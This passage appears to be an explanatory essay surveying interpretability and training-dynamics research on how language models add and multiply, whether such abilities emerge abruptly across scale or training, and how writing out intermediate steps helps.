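Models trained on ordinary text seem to add in a way that few people would think of. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, works out 36 + 59. They used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces part of the network with a more readable approximation. The approximation is made of features, which are units that each respond to a recognisable pattern in the input.

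To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other finds the last digit from a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

This process involves no carrying. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the last digit is enough to determine the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain such sums that way, but the explanation has little to do with what the researchers found inside the model. They report that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish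 are the successes. They check those examples by suppressing features in the real model and seeing whether its output changes as expected.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a way of storing numbers that could supply both the rough size and the last digit. They studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Inside these models, the representation of a number a is close to a weighted combination of

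a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The term a places numbers along a line, with larger numbers further out. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that repeats every T steps. On the ten-step circle, 6, 36 and 96 share a position, which gives their last digit. The line and a circle together make a helix, like the thread of a screw. To add 59 to 36, the model in effect starts at position 6 on the ten-step circle, moves nine steps and arrives at 5, the last digit of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after a method earlier researchers had found in small networks.

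They tested the idea by giving GPT-J the wrong first number, then replacing its internal state for that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.2 units. Using the real internal state for the right number raised it by 8.3, and using a polynomial curve raised it by only 3.1. The helix evidently carries most of the information about the number that the model uses. They could not isolate the step that turns the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum, so the central part of the algorithm is still a hypothesis.

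Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion from nearly the same models. They studied individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a network. To find the ones that matter for 226 − 68, they ran that problem, replaced one neuron's activity with its activity on an unrelated problem such as 21 + 17, and checked how much the answer shifted. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the right answers.

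Nikankin and colleagues could sort 91% of those neurons into types that a person can describe. Some respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others when the first number is even. Each neuron gives a little support to some possible answers, and the model answers 158 because enough of them support it. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that type should help with, and by less on other problems. They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both a general algorithm and a store of memorised answers.

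These two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a separate rule of thumb when studied alone, but like part of a mechanism for reading a dial when grouped with nine others. Nikankin and colleagues also admit that the categories come from the researchers, and warn that models with a token for each digit might work differently.

### A mechanism that works most of the time

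The argument that there is one trick to learn depends more on whether the mechanism is reliable than on whether it counts as an algorithm. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, Llama got 98% of the two-digit sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. All three did worse with larger numbers. Even if GPT-J has a procedure for adding any two numbers below 100, it still gets about one sum in five wrong.

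Nikankin and colleagues looked at why such failures happen. The problems that Llama got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support, so a shortage of relevant neurons does not explain the failures. A model can have mechanisms that cover every problem and still apply them unevenly, which counts against the claim that a model with the trick gets nearly everything right.

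They also followed Pythia through its training, starting at step 23,000 of 143,000 because it was the earliest point they examined at which the model was good at arithmetic. From then on, the neurons took on their final roles steadily. This doesn't rule out the sudden acquisition of a trick, because any jump had probably happened by step 23,000.

GPT-J is about the same size as the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, which got only 12% of two-digit additions right in the tests by Brown and colleagues. The comparison is imperfect because the training text and prompts differed. Still, it shows that a model of this size can have a fairly good mechanism for addition, and that size alone does not determine when one appears.

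### Longer numbers

GPT-3's addition scores fall steeply as the numbers get longer, from 100% with two digits to 9% with five. Even a model that had learned a general procedure would normally score lower on longer sums, because they leave more room for mistakes. If those mistakes are independent, the model's accuracy per column is the nth root of its score on n-digit sums, and it should be about the same for every n.

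The table applies this to the largest GPT-3 model and to the small GPT-2 model that Muffo and colleagues trained on sums with spaces between the digits.

| Implied accuracy per column, % | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B, few-shot | 100 | 93 | 71 | 62 |
| GPT-2, spaced digits | 95 | 92 | 91 | 90 |

GPT-2's scores decline roughly as they would if it applied one procedure with a small, steady error rate. GPT-3's scores don't fit this pattern, because its accuracy per column drops sharply between three and four digits, so whatever it does with short numbers works less well on longer ones.

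A method like the one Lindsey and colleagues found would behave this way. The last digit settles the answer only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. That margin is 5% of a sum near 100 but only 0.005% of a sum near 100,000, and such precision is hard to get from a rough estimate. A model might avoid this problem by splitting long numbers into pieces, but it would then have to handle carries between them. Kantamneni and Tegmark also noticed that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so even within one model, a mechanism for two-digit numbers need not extend to three-digit ones.

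Tokenization is another possible explanation. GPT-3's tokenizer splits four-digit numbers inconsistently, which could disrupt a general procedure at exactly the length where accuracy drops. The GPT-2 results give this explanation some support, since the digits there were visible and accuracy declined gently. But GPT-2 also had thousands of solved sums to learn from, and the networks that Lee and colleagues trained performed consistently at the lengths they were trained on and poorly at others. GPT-3's decline is evidence against its having learned a procedure that it could use equally well at every length, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 lacked a general procedure or had trouble applying one to badly split numbers.

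### Multiplication

Long multiplication also has one procedure for every instance, but there is more to do in each column. In 478 × 356, the hundreds digit of the answer depends on three products, 4 × 6, 7 × 5 and 8 × 3, which add up to 83. A carry of 8 comes in from the tens column and makes it 91, so a pupil writes 1 and carries 9. (The full answer is 170,168.) In general, if the digits of the two numbers are a₀, a₁, a₂ … and b₀, b₁, b₂ …, counted from the units, the total for column k is

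total for column k = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of the total goes into the answer, and the rest is carried to the next column. The middle columns have the most products to add, and every earlier column affects them through the carry.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer on about 80,000 products of two four-digit numbers. They wrote all the numbers with the units first, the order that had made addition easy. After training, the network got about 81% of the digits right but still only about 1% of the answers. That is an average of one and a half wrong digits per eight-digit answer, spread so evenly that almost every answer had at least one. The network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, later learned the third lowest, and never learned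 the four in the middle. Neither longer training nor six times as many layers made a difference.

The same small network could do the task with different training. One method put worked steps into the training examples and gradually removed them until only the question and answer remained. A network trained this way got every test problem right. Another method kept the plain examples but also trained the network to predict the column total (the 91 in the example above) as it wrote each digit, which gave 99% accuracy. So the network had the capacity for the procedure but did not learn it through ordinary training.

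Bai and colleagues saw part of the procedure in the successful network. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected those needed for the current column. The network also stored digits in a repeating pattern much like the dials that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. The network that failed had no comparable structure.

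Researchers disagree about why language models struggle with multiplication. Bai and colleagues blame the difficulty of learning links between distant parts of the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distance arises only because the problem is written on a single line. If the products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. This shows how small the procedure is, but a language model still has to read the problem on one line.

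The larger of the two small networks did no better, but scale may still help eventually. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% after training on multiplication. Even when a single compact procedure exists, a model will not necessarily learn it as soon as it is large enough to hold it.

### Rules and searches

The scrambling tests vary in the same respect. Random insertion can be undone by a very simple rule, deleting everything that is not a letter, but no rule leads from an anagram's scrambled letters to the word. In "criroptuon", only the first and last letters are in place, and a solver has to find which of the 10,080 distinct arrangements of the other eight makes "corruption". In "opoepnnt", the first two and last two letters are in place, and the remaining four have only 24 arrangements. GPT-3 did much better on this second, easier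 type, as one would expect if it was searching among words.

A programmer can solve anagrams by sorting the letters alphabetically and looking them up in a dictionary where each word's letters have been sorted the same way. But this procedure requires the dictionary, and a language model has to learn the spelling of each word in it.

| Task | One rule for every instance? | Main difficulty when writing the answer | Scores as GPT-3 models grow |
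|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | Yes, with 200 cases | Carries from columns not yet written | Near zero, then a steep rise to 80% |
| Two-digit multiplication | Yes, with several products per column | Collecting the right products and carries | Slow rise, then a larger gain to 29% |
| Random insertion | Yes, delete what is not a letter | Turning single letters back into ordinary tokens | Early growth, then a faster rise to 67% |
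| Anagrams | No, a search among known words | Number of possible arrangements | Gradual rise to 15% or 40% |

The anagrams fit Finnveden's argument, since they have no single trick and their scores show no jump from near zero to near perfect. The tasks that do have a single rule fit it less well. Their curves are quite different from one another, and only addition and subtraction came close to perfect scores at the model sizes Brown and colleagues tested. Reversing a word is as simple a rule as any of these, but GPT-3 hardly improved at it. Knowing that a task has a one-line solution would have been little help in predicting which scores were about to jump.

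### A family of shortcuts

Finnveden could accept nearly all of this, because a "trick" could be a family of related, partial shortcuts that together cover the task, rather than a single algorithm. In the same post, he says models improve when "they start assembling heuristics", and gives scrambling and arithmetic as his examples. Nikankin and colleagues found something close to this four years later.

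Such a family can still produce a jump if each shortcut helps with a large share of the questions. The rule that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5 applies to one sum in fifty, however long the numbers are, and 55 such rules give the last digit of every sum. A model that learns them, and also gets better at estimating size, improves on all sums at the same time. Since the model writes only the answer with the most support, scores change little until the right answers start to have more support than the wrong ones, and many may reach that point together. With anagrams, learning to recognise "corruption" from its letters helps with only one word in ten thousand, so scores can only rise a few words at a time.

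This version of the argument explains more of the evidence, but it no longer implies near-perfect scores, because partial shortcuts can leave a model stuck at 80%, as GPT-J was on two-digit sums. A family of shortcuts could also fit any curve, unless someone estimated in advance how many shortcuts a task needs and how many questions each one applies to. That looks feasible for addition, but much less so for most things people want from a language model.

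The jump may also be some evidence of wider ability. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no sums. In one case, Claude was predicting the year of a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The right year was 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended.

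So a mechanism that looks narrow on an arithmetic test can be useful in many kinds of documents. But the model is still doing addition in each case, and these examples come from a single model much more recent than GPT-3. None of these experiments tested whether abilities unrelated to numbers improve when a model learns to add, and the mechanisms they revealed give no reason to expect it.

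## Abrupt learning inside a training run

Research into the mechanisms models use to add has mostly examined finished networks, so it doesn't show how quickly those mechanisms formed. Sudden formation during training might explain why finished models of different sizes show a jump, but a jump during training is different from a jump across scale. In the first, a single model is bad at a task at one step and good at it soon afterwards. In the second, a larger finished model is good at a task that a smaller one is bad at. The GPT-3 scores show a jump across scale and contain no information about what happened during any of the eight training runs.

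Sudden learning during training can cause a jump in performance between model sizes if larger models learn sooner. In the artificial language that Cosma and colleagues built, larger models learned the letter tasks sooner. If every run had stopped at 100,000 steps, only the largest of the three models that read tokens alone would have learned the tasks. A graph of the finished models would have shown two failures and then a success, even though the second-largest model took only about twice as long to learn as the largest.

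Let t(N) be the point in training at which a model with N parameters picks up the ability, and T the length of the run. If each model learns abruptly, finished models score near zero where t(N) exceeds T and high where it doesn't. If learning takes up most of the run, some finished models will have intermediate scores. All eight GPT-3 models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their runs were equally long. Abrupt learning could therefore explain the jump in their scores, provided that larger models learned to add considerably sooner than smaller ones.

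### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) documented the best-known case of abrupt learning in language models. It involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much information to take from every earlier token. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

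Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. (For simplicity, treat each word as one token.) A head in an early layer has already copied into each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" has a record of following "Mrs". A head in a later layer, the induction head, finds the token with that record and raises the probability that the same token comes next. The rule is

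A B … A → B

and it works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in the training text.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much models gain from earlier text by comparing their loss on the 500th token of a passage with their loss on the 50th. At first the gap was under 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period. The models became better at predicting repeated phrases and worse at predicting text that broke an earlier pattern. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for instance, they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

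In small models, induction heads appear to cause the improvement. One-layer models cannot form the necessary pair of heads, and they never improved much. When the researchers changed the design so that each head could also use the preceding token directly, one-layer models did improve, and deeper ones improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all the benefit of earlier text. The evidence for large models is only correlational, and the researchers had as few as 15 snapshots of a run. They also mention that models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would help induction heads and other mechanisms at once.

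Later work on small models also found that improvement came as the induction circuit formed. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), loss suddenly fell to almost zero at that point, and accuracy reached 99.99%. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified task and found that the time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long.

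But induction heads are a poor explanation for a jump across scale, such as the 175B model adding so much better than the 13B one. They formed in about the same window of training in models of very different sizes, and the gap settled at about 0.4 in all of them except the one-layer model. If GPT-3 followed the same schedule, even its smallest model had induction heads before it was 2% of the way through training. These heads may well help a model use the solved sums in its prompt.

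### Memorising first and generalising later

Another well-known case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but learns to answer new ones only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported it in *Grokking*, using networks trained on small sets of artificial problems. Performance on unseen problems rose from chance to perfect, sometimes long after the network had fitted its training data, and the delay was longer with fewer training examples.

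Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network after it has learned its training problems but before it can solve new ones. Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems, and it soon got all of those right. Its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training set (epochs), when it rose to nearly 100%.

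The finished network adds by turning numbers into angles, much as GPT-J seems to do. For each possible answer c, it computes a score close to a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as well, but with five values the cosines largely cancel at wrong answers.

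Once they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues looked for it at earlier points in the run. They calculated how well the network would do on all the problems using only those five frequencies (the restricted loss), and on the training problems without them (the excluded loss).

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen problems | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | The five frequencies play no part |
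| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises, so the network relies more and more on the five frequencies |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | The memorised answers fade away |

The general method grew for about 8,000 epochs while accuracy on new problems barely changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the parameters and so favours solutions that work with smaller ones. Without weight decay or a similar rule, their networks never grokked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related account by Varma and others, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. They used this account to predict two new effects, which experiments then confirmed.

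Grokking is an imperfect model of how GPT-3 learns, because the delay depends on training on a small data set thousands of times. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between the loss on training problems and the loss on unseen problems disappeared. Both losses still fell sharply after some epochs with little progress. Unlike the delay, this sharp fall could also occur in a language model, which reads most of its text only a few times.

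The gradual progress is also easier to find in hindsight, because computing the restricted loss requires knowing which five frequencies the network will end up using. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the sudden change will happen.

### A task with no partial answers

The sparse parity task shows abrupt learning without any memorising. The network sees a string of random bits and must answer 1 if an odd number of a few particular bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. It is not told which bits matter. If three out of 50 matter, there are 19,600 possible sets.

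The task is hard because a nearly correct guess does no better than chance. A learner that has found two of the three bits but guessed the third wrongly will be right half the time, so its accuracy doesn't show how close its guess is.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task, using new examples throughout. Nearly all showed a long stretch of no visible progress and then a rapid fall in errors. Two results suggest that training did not find the right bits by chance. A random search would occasionally succeed early, but the researchers saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs that started from the same parameters also finished at similar times, even when they used different examples.

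"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" argues that training makes steady progress that doesn't show up in accuracy or loss. Averaged over many examples, each adjustment changes the weights on the relevant bits slightly differently from the other weights. These differences build up until the network can use the right bits, and then the errors disappear quickly. The paper proves this for some simplified networks. In one idealised version, the network's error rate stays at 49% or higher for nearly all the time before it succeeds.

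All-or-nothing scoring does not explain this plateau. Loss gives partial credit and stays flat too, so a finer score for the answers would not have revealed the progress. But the task does not always produce a plateau, since errors fell steadily from the start in two of the designs that Barak and colleagues tried.

### Binary addition on both axes

The closest link between abrupt learning and jumps in arithmetic comes from Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including the addition of two binary numbers. For addition, each bit was a separate token and the numbers were written from the smallest place to the largest, so the network could add and carry in that order. No example was repeated within a run.

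The researchers then searched for the best combination of model size and data at each training budget and compared the losses. As the budget grew, loss on addition stayed roughly constant, then fell almost to zero. The same thing happened when they kept the model size fixed and added data, and within single training runs. Across budgets, six of the ten tasks showed a clear change from slow to fast improvement.

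Several explanations for GPT-3's jump cannot apply here, because tokenization did not obscure the digits, loss is a continuous score, and the digits were in an order that suited carrying. Performance on addition still improved abruptly, both during training and across training budgets. For longer numbers, the loss curve had the same shape but dropped at a larger budget, which resembles GPT-3's wider flat stretches on longer sums.

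Naidu and colleagues also looked for hidden progress by training simple classifiers to read the carry from the network's internal state. For the early positions in the answer, the classifiers could read the carry before the loss fell. To check that the finished network used this information, they erased it, and the loss on 16-bit addition rose from 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.031. Erasing a random direction of the same kind left the loss almost unchanged.

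That is a 40-million-fold increase, but from an extremely low starting point. If 0.031 is an average per token, the damaged network still gave the right bit a probability of about 97%. The network evidently uses the carry information, but it either has other ways to get most of the answer or keeps some of that information in a form the erasure missed. Many of the early features faded again after the loss fell, so they may have belonged to a temporary method.

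These networks learned nothing but one task each. In a language model, addition competes with everything else in the training text.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

If models learn particular skills abruptly, the smooth fall of average loss needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed one. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given quantum or not. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and frequency falls as a power law. The k-th quantum on the list helps with a share of tokens

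pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α sets how fast the frequencies fall and ζ(α+1), the sum of 1/k^(α+1) over all k, makes the shares add up to one. Suppose each token depends on one quantum, and the loss on that token is b before the model learns the quantum and a afterwards. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of about

Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss minus a falls as a power law in model size. Many abrupt events can therefore add up to a smooth scaling law.

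Each event has a tiny effect on average loss. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models, an open family that others used to study addition. With that exponent, the thousandth quantum helps with about one token in 22,000. Even if learning it cut the loss on those tokens from 5 to zero, average loss would fall by only 0.0002. That drop would be too small to notice on a graph of overall loss, but a test made up entirely of such tokens would show a large jump.

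"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" demonstrated the idea with 500 versions of the sparse parity task, some much more common than others. Loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different versions, and the average loss followed a power law. Under the quantization model, a test improves suddenly if it depends on one quantum, or on several that are close together on the list, and gradually if it depends on many that are far apart. This would fit GPT-3's gradual improvement on anagrams.

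Learning is less clear-cut on real text than on the parity mixture. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens fell at one particular size, but the loss on most improved at several. In their terms, most tokens depend on many quanta. They admit that it might be simpler to describe learning as smooth at every level of detail, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run per size.

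Rival theories share only part of the quantization model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) also derives a power-law distribution of subtasks, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The parity mixture shows that smooth loss is no evidence against sudden gains in single skills, but it is much less certain that everything a language model learns divides into such skills.

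### Fifty training runs of Pythia

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used repeated training runs, which Michaud and colleagues lacked. They studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size from different random starting points. They had saved copies of the model from every 1,000 steps for most of each 143,000-step run.

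In their main task, copying, the prompt contained a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. They counted a model as having the ability if the right token was its most probable prediction at the end of training, then searched the saved copies for the point where this first happened. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Among the runs that succeeded, the time varied a great deal from seed to seed, but larger models learned sooner on average. Abrupt learning over time can cause a jump across scale when larger models learn sooner.

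The probability of the correct token stayed very low for most of the training before the jump, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability gives partial credit, so exact-match scoring doesn't explain the jump. However, the curves alone can't rule out steady improvement in the odds, because early gains are hard to see on a graph of probability. They also can't rule out a climb over several hundred steps, because Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens.

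The researchers' next experiment is more informative. They took the last copy without the ability and the first copy with it, and ran both on the same prompt. Then they replaced the attention pattern of a single head in the earlier copy with the pattern from the later one, leaving all the parameters alone. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token, and replaced the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together. The earlier copy then recovered most of the later copy's performance. (They left out heads whose pattern had merely shifted towards the very first token, a common habit of such models that says little about the task.)

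In the copying task, two of those heads formed the pair that Olsson and colleagues had described, with one attending to the previous token and the other finding the token to copy. Before the change, both had spread their attention almost evenly. So the earlier checkpoint could already produce the right answer when given the right information, and mainly lacked the ability to attend to the right tokens. The test made this result easier to get, because the researchers picked the heads by their effect on the same prompt and supplied patterns from a model that already attended to the right tokens. It is still much stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the patterns changed the answer.

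Three other tasks gave similar results: finishing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In most runs, models with around 124 million parameters or fewer never learned the last task.

The researchers then built artificial tasks in which they knew the right pattern. In one, a network received 16 bits and had to produce 16 more, each the parity of three of the input bits. The loss fell in steps, and in the step they examined closely, two attention heads had just started attending to the three bits that determined one output. When the researchers nudged every head towards the right positions from the start, the network learned the task almost at once. In another task, each new cell in a row depended on only three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the network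 made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the same kind of nudge, the plateau lasted about 100 steps.

These results suggest a reason larger models learn sooner. More attention heads consistently lowered the final loss on both artificial tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suppose that each head searches for the pattern separately, so more heads make it likelier that one finds it. Greater size did not always help, however, since networks with eight or twelve layers failed on the parity task, while a single-layer network succeeded.

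Even within the copying task, a model learned to answer different prompts at different times, although it used many of the same heads for them. In tests such as GPT-3's, a score averaged over 2,000 sums could therefore rise much more gradually than the model's success on any one sum.

### Two groups of seeds

Most graphs of ability against scale show one training run per size, which is a problem if success depends on the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size on sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on sums of 40 digits. At many sizes, the scores fell into a low group and a high group, with few in between.

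As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. The average score rose much more gradually, because the share of successful runs grew and those runs improved. But a group of high-scoring runs appeared quite suddenly at a smaller size, between two and three layers. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum size at which a network can learn the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so someone who trained one network per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

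Suppose each training run scores either 100% or zero, and that 2 of 10 seeds succeed at one model size and 9 of 10 at the next. The average score then rises from 20% to 90%. Someone who trains only one model of each size will see one of four results, since each model can score either zero or 100%.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Chance | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 72% | A jump from nothing to perfect |
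| 100% | 100% | 18% | No change |
| 0% | 0% | 8% | No sign of the ability |
| 100% | 0% | 2% | A collapse |

The average still climbs steeply, but it starts from 20%, so anyone who had trained all ten smaller models would have known that the task was within reach. Even five runs of the smaller model would miss this about a third of the time. (Ten runs are not many either. If 2 out of 10 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 3% to 56%, which also applies to the Pythia results.)

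The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score based on the loss of the worst token in each answer. They also found two groups on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Training many language models from scratch was too expensive, so they took a finished model with 500 million parameters, randomised its top layer 80 times and retrained each version on news text mixed with exam questions. With 10% exam questions in the mix, some versions ended near zero and others at 25% or more. Since guessing gives 25%, the low group must have been failing to produce valid answers. The groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned the test format, which is much less to learn than the 57 subjects the test covers.

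On the counting task, making the networks wider lowered their average score over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful ones kept getting better. A graph of averages would have made the larger networks look worse at counting, when they had only become less reliable at learning it.

### From these networks to GPT-3

The 13B GPT-3 model got 8% of three-digit additions right, and the 175B model got 80%. A mixture of partial shortcuts, learned at different times, would fit these scores better than a plain split into success and failure. The random seed could still have contributed to the gap, by making the 13B run unlucky or the 175B run lucky. Addition and subtraction improved together at several lengths, but this doesn't rule out luck, because all those scores come from the same two training runs and a lucky run could have raised them all.

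The 13B GPT-3 model is about 30 times larger than the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues studied, and the 175B model is over 400 times larger. Their tasks were elementary, and none involved adding numbers. Naidu, Zhao and their colleagues did study networks that add, but trained them on little else. None of these researchers tracked how addition develops over repeated training runs of a large language model on ordinary text.

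Such an experiment would take a lot of compute. Ten runs of the 13B model alone would use about three-quarters of the training compute of the 175B one, and the sizes in between would need more. Testing earlier copies of existing models would be a smaller first step. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, testing copies saved before step 23,000, where Nikankin and colleagues began, would show whether it learned arithmetic gradually or all at once, though only for one seed and one size.

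## How writing out the steps changes the curve

The GPT-3 models had to begin their answer with the first token they wrote after the question, so they could not write out intermediate steps first. On some tasks, writing out those steps can take a model from near-zero to near-perfect accuracy without adding parameters.

### A fixed amount of work per token

A transformer is a stack of layers, and every token passes through the stack once. At two operations per parameter, the largest GPT-3 model does roughly 350 billion operations to produce a token, whether the token is the answer to 2 × 3 or the start of the answer to 347 × 86. Attention adds somewhat more in long texts. Each layer can build only on the layers below it, and this model has 96 layers, so a long enough chain of dependent steps will not fit into one pass.

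When a model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input and is processed again from the first layer. Writing a hundred tokens of working gives the model a hundred passes through its layers, and each pass can use what the earlier ones produced.

The product 347 × 86 is 29,842. A model that answers directly, one digit per token, has to begin with the 2. Rounding 347 to 350 gives 30,100, which begins with a 3, so a rough estimate is not enough. In long multiplication, the thousands column contains 3 × 8, or 24, and a carry of 5 makes it 29. A carry of 6 would have made it 30 and changed the first digit. To find that carry, the model needs 3 × 6 and 4 × 8 from the hundreds column, plus the carry from the tens column, before it writes anything. With a tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left, the first token would have to be 298, which is even harder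 to produce.

A model that writes its working can do one small thing at a time:

- 347 × 6: 7 × 6 is 42, write 2 and carry 4. Then 4 × 6 + 4 is 28, write 8 and carry 2. Then 3 × 6 + 2 is 20. The line is 2,082.
- 347 × 80: write 0 for the units. Then 7 × 8 is 56, write 6 and carry 5. Then 4 × 8 + 5 is 37, write 7 and carry 3. Then 3 × 8 + 3 is 27. The line is 27,760.
- Adding the two lines column by column gives 29,842.

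The written-out multiplication has six small products and five column sums. Each needs at most one entry from the multiplication table, or two digits to add, and a carry. If the model gets each of the eleven steps right 94% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole product right about half the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Each extra step is another chance for error, so writing out the steps helps only if they are much easier than answering directly. For multiplication they are, since the small networks trained by Bai and colleagues on questions and answers alone hardly learned the procedure.

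### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that language models did well on tasks they could finish "in one pass" but struggled to add integers or work out what a computer program would do. They trained transformers to write the intermediate steps in a "scratchpad", which greatly improved performance on tasks ranging from long addition to running arbitrary programs.

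Chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and others introduced in 2022, gets a model to write out similar steps without further training. The solved examples in the prompt include the reasoning as well as the answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes a scratchpad, a workspace where later steps reuse stored results, from a chain of thought, which lets intermediate values appear in order without managing them.

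Chain-of-thought prompting helped only larger models. In their catalogue of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues found that it began to beat ordinary prompting at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute, or roughly 100 billion parameters. But the scratchpad helped models with 40 million parameters do eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning on worked examples. The tasks differ, so the gap of more than a thousandfold is only a loose comparison, but the size at which written steps start to help evidently depends a great deal on training. One plausible reason for a threshold is that small models get individual steps wrong too often to complete the whole sequence. If a model got each step right 80% of the time, it would get all eleven steps above right only 9% of the time.

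Developers have since built reasoning models, which by default write long stretches of working, often called thinking, before they reply. They train these models by rewarding correct final answers.

### Multiplication in 2026

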